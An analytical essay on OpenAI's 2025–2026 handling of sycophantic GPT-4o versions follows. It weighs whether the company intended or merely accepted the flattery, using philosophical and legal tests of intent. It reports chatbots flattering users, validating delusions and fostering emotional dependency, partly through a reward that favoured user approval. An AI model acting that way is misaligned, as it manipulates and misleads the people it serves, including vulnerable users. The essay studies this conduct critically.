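On Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, Altman posted on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The date of the post comes from Del Valle, *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman*. OpenAI decided to withdraw HH the same day. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's ‘annoying’ new personality*, also attributed the change to a series of updates and described it as apparently unintentional. OpenAI replaced HH with the previous update, GG, from late March, which Altman had apparently just included in his criticism.

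The inference depends on what Altman meant by "couple" and on whether OpenAI went back to the March version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, names a version from November 2024, but that is probably wrong. The New York Times gives the March version's internal name, and OpenAI wrote that it went back to the "previous" version. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026), a later Wall Street Journal article, also reports that OpenAI returned to a March version, which "remained sycophantic" according to the text that To Vima reprinted. If the November date were right, most of the case for acceptance at this point would disappear.

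OpenAI told users that the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour. A model could be more balanced than HH and still be too sycophantic. OpenAI did not mention in the two posts that it also had doubts about the restored version.

The New York Times reports that OpenAI chose GG because the March update had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains by going back further. This is the clearest tradeoff in the chronology. OpenAI knew about the fault and could have returned to an older version, but it kept GG for the gains. Unlike the release of HH, this decision can't be explained by a missing test, because Altman had already described the problem in public.

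The benefit, however, was capability. Nothing in the reporting indicates that OpenAI kept GG because flattered users came back more often. The example is evidence that the company accepted some sycophancy, but only weak evidence that it did so for engagement.

Going back one version is also the obvious thing to do in an emergency, because it's quick and engineers know that the previous version works with the rest of the product. This is a good defence of OpenAI's choice on 27 April, but a weaker one for leaving GPT-4o as the default until August. During those months, OpenAI could have made an older version the default and kept the March one for people who wanted help with code. It could also have relied on stronger instructions against flattery, and it did promise to refine its system prompts for this purpose. Nothing the company has published makes clear whether those instructions made much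 difference to GG.

It is harder to establish how much harm OpenAI could have expected. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it couldn't tell how common the problem was.

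OpenAI had also worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month, beginning in the autumn of 2024. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT the most. This meant that a company could not treat heavy use as a sign of wellbeing, though it did not show that ChatGPT harmed these people, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Altman's remark shows that he thought the recent versions flattered users too much, but not that he expected them to feed anyone's delusions.

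### New tests, GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even if it couldn't measure them exactly and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of updates. According to Schechner and colleagues, it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring, and it says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. These measures are consistent with OpenAI regarding HH as a failure, since a company content with flattery would have had little reason to let testers' impressions override good user metrics.

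In its 4 August statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. The company introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and said it had worked with over 90 physicians on ways to evaluate difficult conversations.

GPT-5 came out later that month. OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and outside experts mostly agreed that it was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health issues, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. In October, OpenAI changed GPT-5 again and reported 65% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines on mental health.

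OpenAI had meant GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o entirely. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. The company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. By then it knew far more than it had in April, and it had just published an admission about delusion and dependency. It could have kept GPT-4o retired or brought it back for a fixed period.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that these users needed more time to move work such as creative projects to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. This is a reasonable argument because adults had asked for the model and had to select it themselves, and some credited it with helping them through a crisis. OpenAI also says it redirected some conversations with people in distress to safer models.

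The company understood the risk of keeping GPT-4o available. In a public question session in late October, Altman called it a model that some users loved and that "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", as Schechner reports. In the same session he promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. Of all the decisions, this one has the best direct evidence that the company accepted a known risk, because the person in charge described both the harm and the reason for keeping the model. Users' freedom to choose is also a stronger defence of this decision than of the others, because the sycophantic version in April had been the default and most of its users had never asked for it.

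### The growth goal and the December memo

In October, Turley declared a new "code orange", this time about competition. Four employees with access to the message told the New York Times that he said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with goals, including the 5% rise in daily active users.

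OpenAI says this kind of growth is compatible with users' welfare. It calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She also repeated its view that return visits are a sign of usefulness.

This argument has some merit. A count of daily users includes each person once, so keeping someone talking longer that day doesn't raise it. A company can also raise it in harmless ways, such as making the chatbot faster or helping people find features they didn't know about. Schechner and colleagues report that Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's product work, had argued for these improvements.

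HH is nevertheless an awkward case for the argument about return visits, because people came back more often to a version that OpenAI itself soon judged to be bad for them. They may have done so partly because of its better memory or fresher data, but the metric could not distinguish those benefits from the flattery. By October the company had seen that return visits could rise even when a version was bad for users. In his message, Turley also described the safer chatbot's failure to connect as a problem, which put some pressure on staff to make it warmer but was far from an instruction to make it flatter people.

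The December memo, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) dates to Monday 1 December, is more specific. Altman told employees to delay other projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, his top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals", and he said, as an example, that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena.

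Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to increase the kind of training that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst aspects of that training and could now benefit from it. The memo's wording supports their interpretation but also allows another. "Better use" could mean giving users' choices more weight, or it could mean filtering out choices that mostly reward flattery. The LM Arena example makes the first meaning more likely, because that ranking measures which answers people prefer, and a model can rise in it without becoming more useful.

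A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that it can make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". If that is accurate, the company had safeguards that it had lacked in April, and they may prove good enough. But it was still taking a risk, and it could no longer say it did not know what overusing user feedback might do.

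Later models provide only a partial check. The Insider's Russian-language report *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства* describes an April 2026 study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. The study found that GPT-4o tended to support users' delusions, whereas GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised people to seek help. This is good evidence that OpenAI's newer models had improved, but it doesn't test the memo's effect. OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.2 within about a week of the memo, too soon for the memo to have changed much of the training. A fair test would use the same conversations to compare models that OpenAI trained before and after the memo.

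It is also unclear what the push achieved commercially. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed a separate target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI may still have optimised for that target, and meeting it would not have shown that flattery was the cause.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and because feedback from people who liked it had already shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement went ahead and that developers could still use the models through the company's API.

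People briefed on the decision told Schechner that officials had also cited safety in internal meetings, saying that OpenAI found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since a company can have several reasons for retiring a product. But the public reasons were about popularity and replacement, and the safety reason came out only through reporters, much as the reason for keeping GG had.

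Use of GPT-4o was low partly because of OpenAI's own restrictions. By the time of the announcement, people had to pay at least $20 a month for the model and select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was retired.

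The retirement favours OpenAI's claim that it did not want the harm, but how strongly depends on when officials concluded that the harm was hard to contain. The company kept the model for about six months after first trying to withdraw it. OpenAI acted fairly promptly if officials reached that conclusion only in January, but they accepted the risk for several more months if they had reached it by October, when Altman promised to keep the model.

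### Documents that would settle the open questions

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about records that OpenAI has or could easily produce. Some of them would considerably change how to interpret a decision.

| Document | Would favour error if | Would favour acceptance if |
|---|---|---|
| Model Behavior's Slack messages from before 24 April 2025 | Decision-makers heard only about an odd tone | Decision-makers read specific complaints about flattery |
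| Test results for HH and the other finalists | HH was clearly better on quality as well as on user metrics | A less flattering finalist was as capable but brought back fewer users |
| Sycophancy scores for GG and older versions | GG looked only slightly worse, or no worse | GG was clearly worse and OpenAI left it as the default anyway |
| Staff warnings about user signals | They were vague or never reached managers | They predicted harm to vulnerable users and managers dismissed them |
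| Reward weights and sycophancy scores after the December memo | OpenAI filtered the signals and expected no more flattery | OpenAI raised their weight, saw more flattery and released the model |

Comparing HH trained with and without the thumbs-up reward would show how much of the flattery came from that reward and how much was already present because of LUPO or something else. If the post-mortem is right that the thumbs-up signal was new in April, that signal can't have caused the March version's sycophancy. OpenAI's public account gives a cause for HH but not for GG.

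Investigators have begun to request material of this kind. A June 2026 subpoena from the New York attorney general covers how OpenAI maintains user engagement and, unusually, its models' sycophancy (Ynetnews, *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*). OpenAI responded to the wider investigation by several states by pointing to its protections for minors and people in difficult situations (Fortune, 2026). Eight other states sued the company on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026), but no court has established this.

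Such cases can make internal messages public. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, reported that the head of ChatGPT had given that warning in documents unsealed in September 2026 in a copyright case. The documents are unrelated to GPT-4o's flattery. The public evidence about the April release still consists mainly of OpenAI's own posts and what its employees told reporters.

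## Telling an intended effect from an accepted one

Managers may know that an update will harm some users without trying to harm them. People disagree about whether to call such harm intended, and full access to a company's records would not settle that question. Philosophers and lawyers have developed several tests for whether a harm is intended, mostly for cases of killing.

A hypothetical example makes the tests easier to compare. A company A/B tests a new version of its chatbot, and the share of users who come back rises by 5 percentage points. Its analysts attribute 4 of those points to more validating language, such as telling users that their ideas are important, and 1 to faster answers. Safety reviewers find that the validating language worsens delusions in a few users. The managers read both reports and launch the new version.

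A quick way to classify an effect is to imagine the launch without it. The gain would shrink from 5 points to 1 without the validating language, so the language is a means to the gain. The gain would still be 5 points if no users' delusions had worsened, so the worsened delusions look like a side effect. They would look less like a side effect if some users came back because of their delusions.

*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on criminal law, expresses a similar idea in terms of failure. A woman who expects her act to cause a death does not intend the death if the act "will not have failed if no one dies". By this test, the managers did not intend to worsen anyone's delusions, because the launch would have been just as successful if every user had stayed well.

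### Bentham's chain of motives

The classic distinction between directly and obliquely intentional consequences comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect did not help cause the act. Bentham also divided directly intentional consequences into ultimate ones, which would be enough to motivate the person by themselves, and mediate ones, which the person wants only because they lead to something else.

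His example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag but saw that he was just as likely to kill the king, the king's death was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king out of hatred, the death was ultimately intentional, and if he killed him to rob the body, it was mediately intentional.

In the launch example, the validating language is mediately intentional and the worsened delusions are obliquely intentional. Bentham called both "intentional", but many later writers would say the managers did not intend the delusions at all. Some arguments about whether a company "intended" a harm are therefore only about how broadly to use the word.

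Bentham's test depends on what the managers had in mind as well as what caused the gain. If they had seen only the headline figure of 5 points, the validating language would still have produced most of the gain, but it would not have been part of their reason for launching. Because they also saw the analysts' breakdown, the language was a means they chose. An investigator should therefore find out who saw such a breakdown, and when.

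### What an intention commits someone to

Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines running a marathon knowing that it will wear down his sneakers. If he notices the wear and keeps running, he wears them down intentionally, but he doesn't intend to, because he isn't looking for ways to wear them down. He does intend to get to the track by 9 a.m., even if only to run the race, and he will plan how to get there on time.

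*Contrastive Intentions* (Peet, 2023) lists three features of intention from Bratman's later work. Someone who intends a result has to work out how to achieve it, can't rationally choose an option that rules it out while keeping the intention, and usually tries to bring it about. In Bratman's best-known illustration, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, one pilot bombs a school to terrorise the enemy's population. Another bombs a munitions factory, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. Both expect to kill the children, but only the first pilot's plan depends on their deaths.

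These features are useful because they leave traces in a company's behaviour after the launch.

| Situation | Validating language | Worsened delusions |
|---|---|---|
| A later update happens to reduce it | Staff try to bring it back | Nobody tries to bring them back |
| A proposed fix would remove it | Staff count this against the fix | Staff count this in favour of the fix |
| Staff plan the next version | They look for more effective ways to validate users | They do not look for ways to worsen delusions |

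If the staff tried to restore a lost effect, that would be strong evidence that they had intended it. In an October 2025 message, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT treated the safer chatbot's failure to connect with users as a problem. This is weak evidence that the staff intended flattery, because the message concerned connection in general. Monitoring an effect is weaker evidence of intent than trying to restore it. Bratman points out that a runner might track the wear on his sneakers to measure distance, without intending to wear them down. Similarly, a company may measure emotional reliance because it wants more of it or because its safety team wants less.

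Bratman separated the two ideas because we use the word "intentionally" partly to assign responsibility, and we hold people responsible for harm they foresaw. He could therefore say that the runner wore down his sneakers intentionally without claiming that the runner had planned to. On this view, a company can't escape responsibility for the delusions by showing that nobody wanted them.

Peet offers a more precise way to describe an accepted effect. His example is Ben, whom a billionaire pays to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and doesn't want to kill them, but he keeps pumping for the money. Peet thinks Ben doesn't intend to kill the family, but does intend to kill them *rather than* stop pumping. Ben doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live, since he would spare them if he could still get paid.

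The managers, likewise, intend to let some delusions worsen rather than give up the 5 points. Peet's theory is controversial, and someone could reasonably say that this describes the managers' priorities rather than an intention. But the wording is useful either way because it specifies the alternative they rejected. If they could have launched the faster answers alone, they accepted the harm to gain 4 points, not 5.

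### Double effect and the problem of closeness

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace back to Thomas Aquinas, uses the distinction between means and side effects to judge whether an act is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
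3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The person has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Many defenders also require people to minimise the harm, even if this means giving up some of the benefit.

The launch may meet the first three conditions, but it probably fails the fourth. More return visits mainly benefit the company, and worsening someone's delusions is a serious harm. The managers also did little to minimise that harm, since they could have launched the faster answers without the validating language. Calling a harm a side effect is therefore not enough to justify it. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, which is wrong even if the doctor only wants to relieve the pain.

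A more difficult problem is separating a harm from the means. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that his neighbours are controlling his thoughts, and the chatbot agrees. The company wanted its chatbot to validate users, and agreeing with him does that. Strengthening his delusion could be a further effect of agreeing, or agreeing with a delusion could be the same thing as strengthening it. In this case, the harm is so close to the means that it seems artificial to say the company intended one but not the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution.

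Warren Quinn, whose proposal the encyclopedia discusses, avoided some of the difficulty by asking instead whether the person deliberately involved the victims in something to further a purpose, and whether that involvement harmed them. If so, the harm needs a stronger justification, even if it was of no use to anyone. The company deliberately used validating language on the man to bring him back, and this harmed him. If he then threatened a neighbour, the neighbour's case would be different, because the company's plan did not involve the neighbour.

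Quinn's version seems to suit chatbots better than the traditional one. The company could reply that it was aiming at users in general, not at people with delusions. That reply would be more convincing if the company had tried to keep the validating language away from users who showed signs of delusion, and had not counted their visits toward the 5 points.

### A formal counterfactual test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned the idea of removing an effect into a calculation. Their basic thought is that people intend a result if they would not have bothered to act had the act made no difference to it. Let *a* be the action taken, *a*′ an alternative, *u* the value the agent puts on the outcome, and *O* a set of results. The agent intends to affect the results in *O* if

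E[ u(a) ] ≤ E[ u(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a) ],

provided that no smaller part of *O* would also satisfy this. (If there are several alternatives, the test uses the best of them.) In other words, if the agent could have those results without acting, not acting would be at least as good.

To apply this to the launch, suppose the managers value each point of return visits at 1 unit, count the worsened delusions as a loss of 1 unit, and spend 0.5 units on the launch. Launching is then worth 5 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5 units. Not launching is normally worth 0, but the table shows what it would be worth if some of the results happened anyway.

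| Results that happen without a launch | Value of not launching | At least 3.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits rise by 5 points | 5 | Yes |
| Delusions worsen in a few users | −1 | No |
| The old version gives faster answers | 1 | No |
| The old version uses validating language | 4 − 1 = 3 | No |
| The old version does both | 5 − 1 = 4 | Yes |

The managers therefore intend the return visits. They also intend the validating language and the faster answers, because the launch would be pointless if it produced neither, though not if it produced only one. They do not intend the delusions, because they would have no reason to cancel the launch if no delusions occurred.

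The result changes if dependent users supply enough of the gain. Suppose that 2 of the 4 points come from people who return because their delusions have worsened. If all the other improvements happened without a launch, return visits would rise by only 3 points, and the managers would still prefer to launch. They would lose interest only if the delusions also worsened without a launch, so the worsening counts as intended. With these numbers, dependent users must supply more than 1.5 points, the amount needed to outweigh both the harm, as the managers weigh it, and the expense of launching. The calculation uses the managers' beliefs, so it matters whether anyone at the company estimated how much of the gain came from these users.

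The result also depends on the alternative used for comparison. If the managers had been choosing between the full version and one with only the faster answers, they would have got the faster answers either way, so the test would count the validating language as intended but not the faster answers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of someone choosing between two jobs with the same salary. The person intends to earn the salary if the alternative is unemployment, but not if it is the other job.

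The calculation doesn't solve the problem of closeness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it from killing five. Whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death if the model treats them as separate events, and intends the death if the model treats them as one. A model of the launch could likewise treat "agreeing with a delusion" and "strengthening it" as one event or two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model.

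They define blame separately, so a company can be blameworthy for a harm that it did not intend. The degree of blame for choosing *a* over *a*′ is

δ × ( N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0) ) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely *a* made the harm, *c* is the cost of each action, and *N* determines how much cost can reduce blame. If worsened delusions were nearly certain with the full version and 30% likely without the validating language, δ would be about 0.7. The company might claim that giving up 4 points of return visits is a cost of 4 units. The company's degree of blame would then fall to 0.56 with *N* = 20, or to 0.14 with *N* = 5. If lost visits don't count as a relevant cost, the degree of blame stays at 0.7. The formula can't determine whether lost business should reduce blame.

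### Why harmful side effects seem more intentional

Whether people call a side effect intentional can depend on whether it is harmful or helpful, so their use of the word is not a neutral guide to what was intended. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company's chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. In one story the programme harms the environment, and 82% of readers said he harmed it intentionally. In the other it helps the environment, and 77% said he did not help it intentionally.

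Knobe found the same pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant who doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order put them in the line of fire, 77% said he did so intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave characters who caused harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but gave those who helped only 1.4 for praise. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups. McGuire (2014), however, argues that the effect may be an artefact of asking people about hypothetical cases.

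Peet reports another result from Knobe that supports Bratman's distinction. In similar cases, most people who say that someone caused a harm intentionally still avoid saying that the person *intended* to cause it.

The chairman closely resembles a manager who says that the company only wanted more return visits. Readers who feel sure that the company worsened delusions intentionally can test that judgment by imagining that the validating language had instead made a few lonely users more confident, and that the managers had known this but not cared. If it would seem wrong to say that the managers helped those users intentionally, then "intentionally" probably expresses disapproval in the harmful case, not a finding about what the managers were trying to do. The disapproval may well be justified, but it needs a separate argument.

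### Whose intention counts

So far we have assumed that the managers knew all the facts when they decided. In practice, the engineers may know that the new version is more validating, while a product manager knows only that return visits are up. The company may then let an A/B test decide, but someone still chose what to measure and agreed to launch whichever version won. If nobody looked into why that version won, the company intended the return visits but not the validating language.

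A company could take advantage of this by keeping its decision-makers ignorant. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blame partly addresses this problem, because it allows people to be judged by what they should have believed. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and whose patient dies. The doctor thought the drug was safe, but it's reasonable to judge him as if he had read the warnings. Similarly, a manager who leaves a safety review unread can be blameworthy for the resulting harm, but this doesn't show that the manager intended it.

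Dividing a decision among many people can also make everyone's share of the blame look too small. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each can say that holding back would have made no difference, although together they could easily have saved the fish. An earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern gives a person responsibility of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of other people who would have had to change their votes to make that person's vote decisive. In a unanimous vote of 11 people, five others would have had to switch, so each voter has responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has full responsibility.

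A manager's responsibility for a launch therefore depends on how the company approves launches. If a majority of 11 managers can approve one, each can blame the others. If any one of them could have blocked it, each is fully responsible by this measure.

It seems best to judge a company's intention by looking at the people with the authority to approve or stop the launch. An engineer's private hope that users will become dependent is not the company's aim unless someone with that authority shares it or knowingly lets it guide the product. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, takes a similar approach to many corporate crimes. Under it, a corporation can be guilty if its board or a senior manager authorised the offence or "recklessly tolerated" it.

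### Whether a dark pattern needs intent

A dark pattern is an interface that tricks people into doing things they would rather not do, such as a website that lets them subscribe with one click but makes them phone to cancel. Goedecke's *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* applied the term to chatbots that praise users and so keep them talking longer. Some readers objected that AI companies hadn't intended the sycophancy, which had emerged from training.

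Goedecke replied that dark patterns can be accidental, because a user who can't unsubscribe doesn't care whether the company broke the button on purpose. He also argued that AI companies have made their chatbots sycophantic largely on purpose, to score well on benchmarks and retain users.

The reply about accidents is sensible from the user's point of view, but it conflicts with Goedecke's own definition of dark patterns as "designed to trick users". Calling every harmful accident a dark pattern would also hide the difference between an accident and a harm that the company chooses to keep. Suppose the unsubscribe button breaks by accident, and the company decides not to repair it after noticing that cancellations have fallen. Sycophancy may likewise be unintended when a model first learns it but deliberate by the time the company releases the next version.

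The claim that companies did it on purpose needs evidence about particular companies. Goedecke quotes a post by Mikhail Parakhin, whom he describes as an AI insider, about work on a memory feature. Users had reacted badly to seeing descriptions of themselves such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and Parakhin wrote that this was the reason for "the extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The post is only one person's account, but if it is right, someone chose flattery to avoid offending users, and not necessarily to keep them talking.

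It is also hard to call validation a dark pattern, because dark patterns get people to do things they would prefer not to do, and many users enjoy validation and would choose it. The term fits best when people don't realise the praise is unreliable, or later wish they had stopped talking sooner. Either can happen regardless of what the company intended.

The effect is usually enough to judge a product. A regulator that wants the unsubscribe button fixed does not need to know why it broke. Intent matters more for deciding how much to blame the company and predicting whether it will do the same thing again.

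### Legal standards of intent

The Model Penal Code replaced older, vaguer terms for guilty states of mind with four defined ones. Worsening someone's delusions is not necessarily a crime, but the terms are still useful for describing the state of mind behind the launch.

| State of mind | Meaning for a harmful result | Version of the launch that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Managers want users to become deluded because deluded users come back |
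| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Managers accept the review's finding and launch anyway |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Managers hear a credible warning and launch without checking it |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Nobody considers the risk, although a careful developer would have |

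The Code also requires that recklessness and negligence be gross departures from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

Large numbers of users make it harder to tell knowledge from recklessness. Suppose 10 million people use the chatbot, and each has a 1 in 2 million chance of a worsened delusion. The company should expect about five cases, and the chance of at least one is over 99%, so harm to someone is practically certain. But a firm that builds a long bridge can also predict that some workers will be injured, and few people would say it knowingly injures them. Recklessness may be the better description of many such decisions, because it takes into account whether the risk was justified.

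The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies less on state of mind. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because an effect is enough, a regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. A company could still argue that it did not use a manipulative technique "purposefully", particularly if it chose the flattering version because that version won an A/B test and nobody knew why.

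That argument would be less useful against a neighbouring ban on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban has the same wording about objectives and effects but does not require a purposefully manipulative technique. A regulator might rely on it if a user's delusions came from a disability, but would have to show that the chatbot exploited the disability rather than merely failed to recognise it.

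China has written rules specifically for chatbots that imitate people. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes a draft that would have prohibited designs "intended to" replace real-world social interaction, manipulate users' psychology, or encourage addiction and emotional reliance. A rule about design goals is easier for a company to meet than one about effects. In the launch example, the company could say that it wanted more return visits and that emotional reliance was only a side effect. That defense would fail if internal documents showed that the company was trying to increase visits by making users emotionally reliant, because a designer intends the means as well as the goal.

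The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that they came into force on 15 July. Article 2 of the final text covers services that provide *continuing* emotional interaction, according to a law firm's Japanese translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The agency's draft, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), covered emotional interaction without that qualification. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* reports that the design requirement is now in Article 10. Anyone judging a product under the measures should use that article's wording rather than summaries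 of the draft.

### What the eight US states allege

The suits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 allege several states of mind. Arizona's attorney general made the strongest claim about purpose. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she said that OpenAI "engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors" and gave it "a trained tendency toward agreement". In the terms of the launch example, her claim treats agreement as a means and compulsive use as a goal.

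Other descriptions of the suits could be true even if OpenAI never wanted anyone to use ChatGPT compulsively. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) reports an allegation that the company "knowingly misled" the public about the chatbot's risks. That allegation concerns what OpenAI knew when it described the product. *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that prosecutors described a "reckless pursuit of profit". That phrase suggests that OpenAI disregarded a risk, although it may be rhetoric rather than a precise legal claim.

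Purpose matters less to the legal claims than the press release suggests. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe although its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people. Under many state consumer-protection laws, a misleading claim can be unlawful even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone, though penalties often depend on whether it acted knowingly or wilfully. Geo News reports that the states also argue that OpenAI created a public nuisance by exposing residents to health and safety risks. They want court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, along with penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who came to harm.

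OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). He added that "no system is perfect", and the company offered to work with states on industry-wide policies. Later safeguards are some evidence that OpenAI did not want the harm, but they don't show what it knew when it released earlier versions. To prove its claim about purpose, Arizona would need evidence like the analysts' breakdown in the launch example, showing that decision-makers knew agreement was increasing compulsive use and chose it for that reason. To show that OpenAI misled consumers, the states could rely mainly on what it told the public and what its own tests had found by then.

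## Assigning a class and choosing a response

A verdict on a flattering chatbot has to combine what caused the flattery, what the developer was aiming for, and what people at the company knew and did. Four questions cover these points:

1. Did the metric cause the behaviour?
2. Does the behaviour serve the purpose for which the developer chose the metric?
3. Who at the company knew of the behaviour, and when?
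4. What did they do after that?

The questions and the five classes that follow from them combine the research and legal ideas described so far. They are not an established standard, and others could reasonably divide the cases differently.

### From four questions to five classes

A metric can cause a behaviour when developers use it to train the chatbot, filter its drafts, or choose between finished versions. If they used it in none of these ways, the behaviour has another cause, such as the example responses in fine-tuning or the system prompt. The developer may still be at fault, but changing the metric won't help. The best evidence that a metric caused a behaviour is a comparison between versions that differ only in the metric, like Meta's three versions with different weights on Love reactions.

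The purpose is whatever the developer hoped to get by raising the metric. Some behaviour defeats that purpose, and some serves it. Much behaviour does neither and only accompanies a higher score, so its class depends on what the developer knew and did.

| Class | Relation to the purpose | What the developer knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Defeats it, though it raises the reward | Varies |
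| Intended effect | Is the purpose (an end) or the chosen way to achieve it (a means) | Wanted it |
| Accepted side effect | Not part of it | Knew of it and kept it for the sake of something else |
| Disregarded risk | Not part of it | Had good reason to expect it and went ahead without checking |
| Unforeseen failure | Not part of it | Had no good reason to expect it |

"Exploit" describes what went wrong with the reward, while the other labels mainly describe the developer's part in it. An exploit can therefore have a second label. If staff had warned that a thumbs-up reward would produce flattery and nobody tested for it, the flattery is both an exploit and a disregarded risk. "Disregarded risk" covers both managers who ignore a warning and managers who never look for a well-known problem. Those who ignore a warning are usually more to blame, so it's worth recording which happened.

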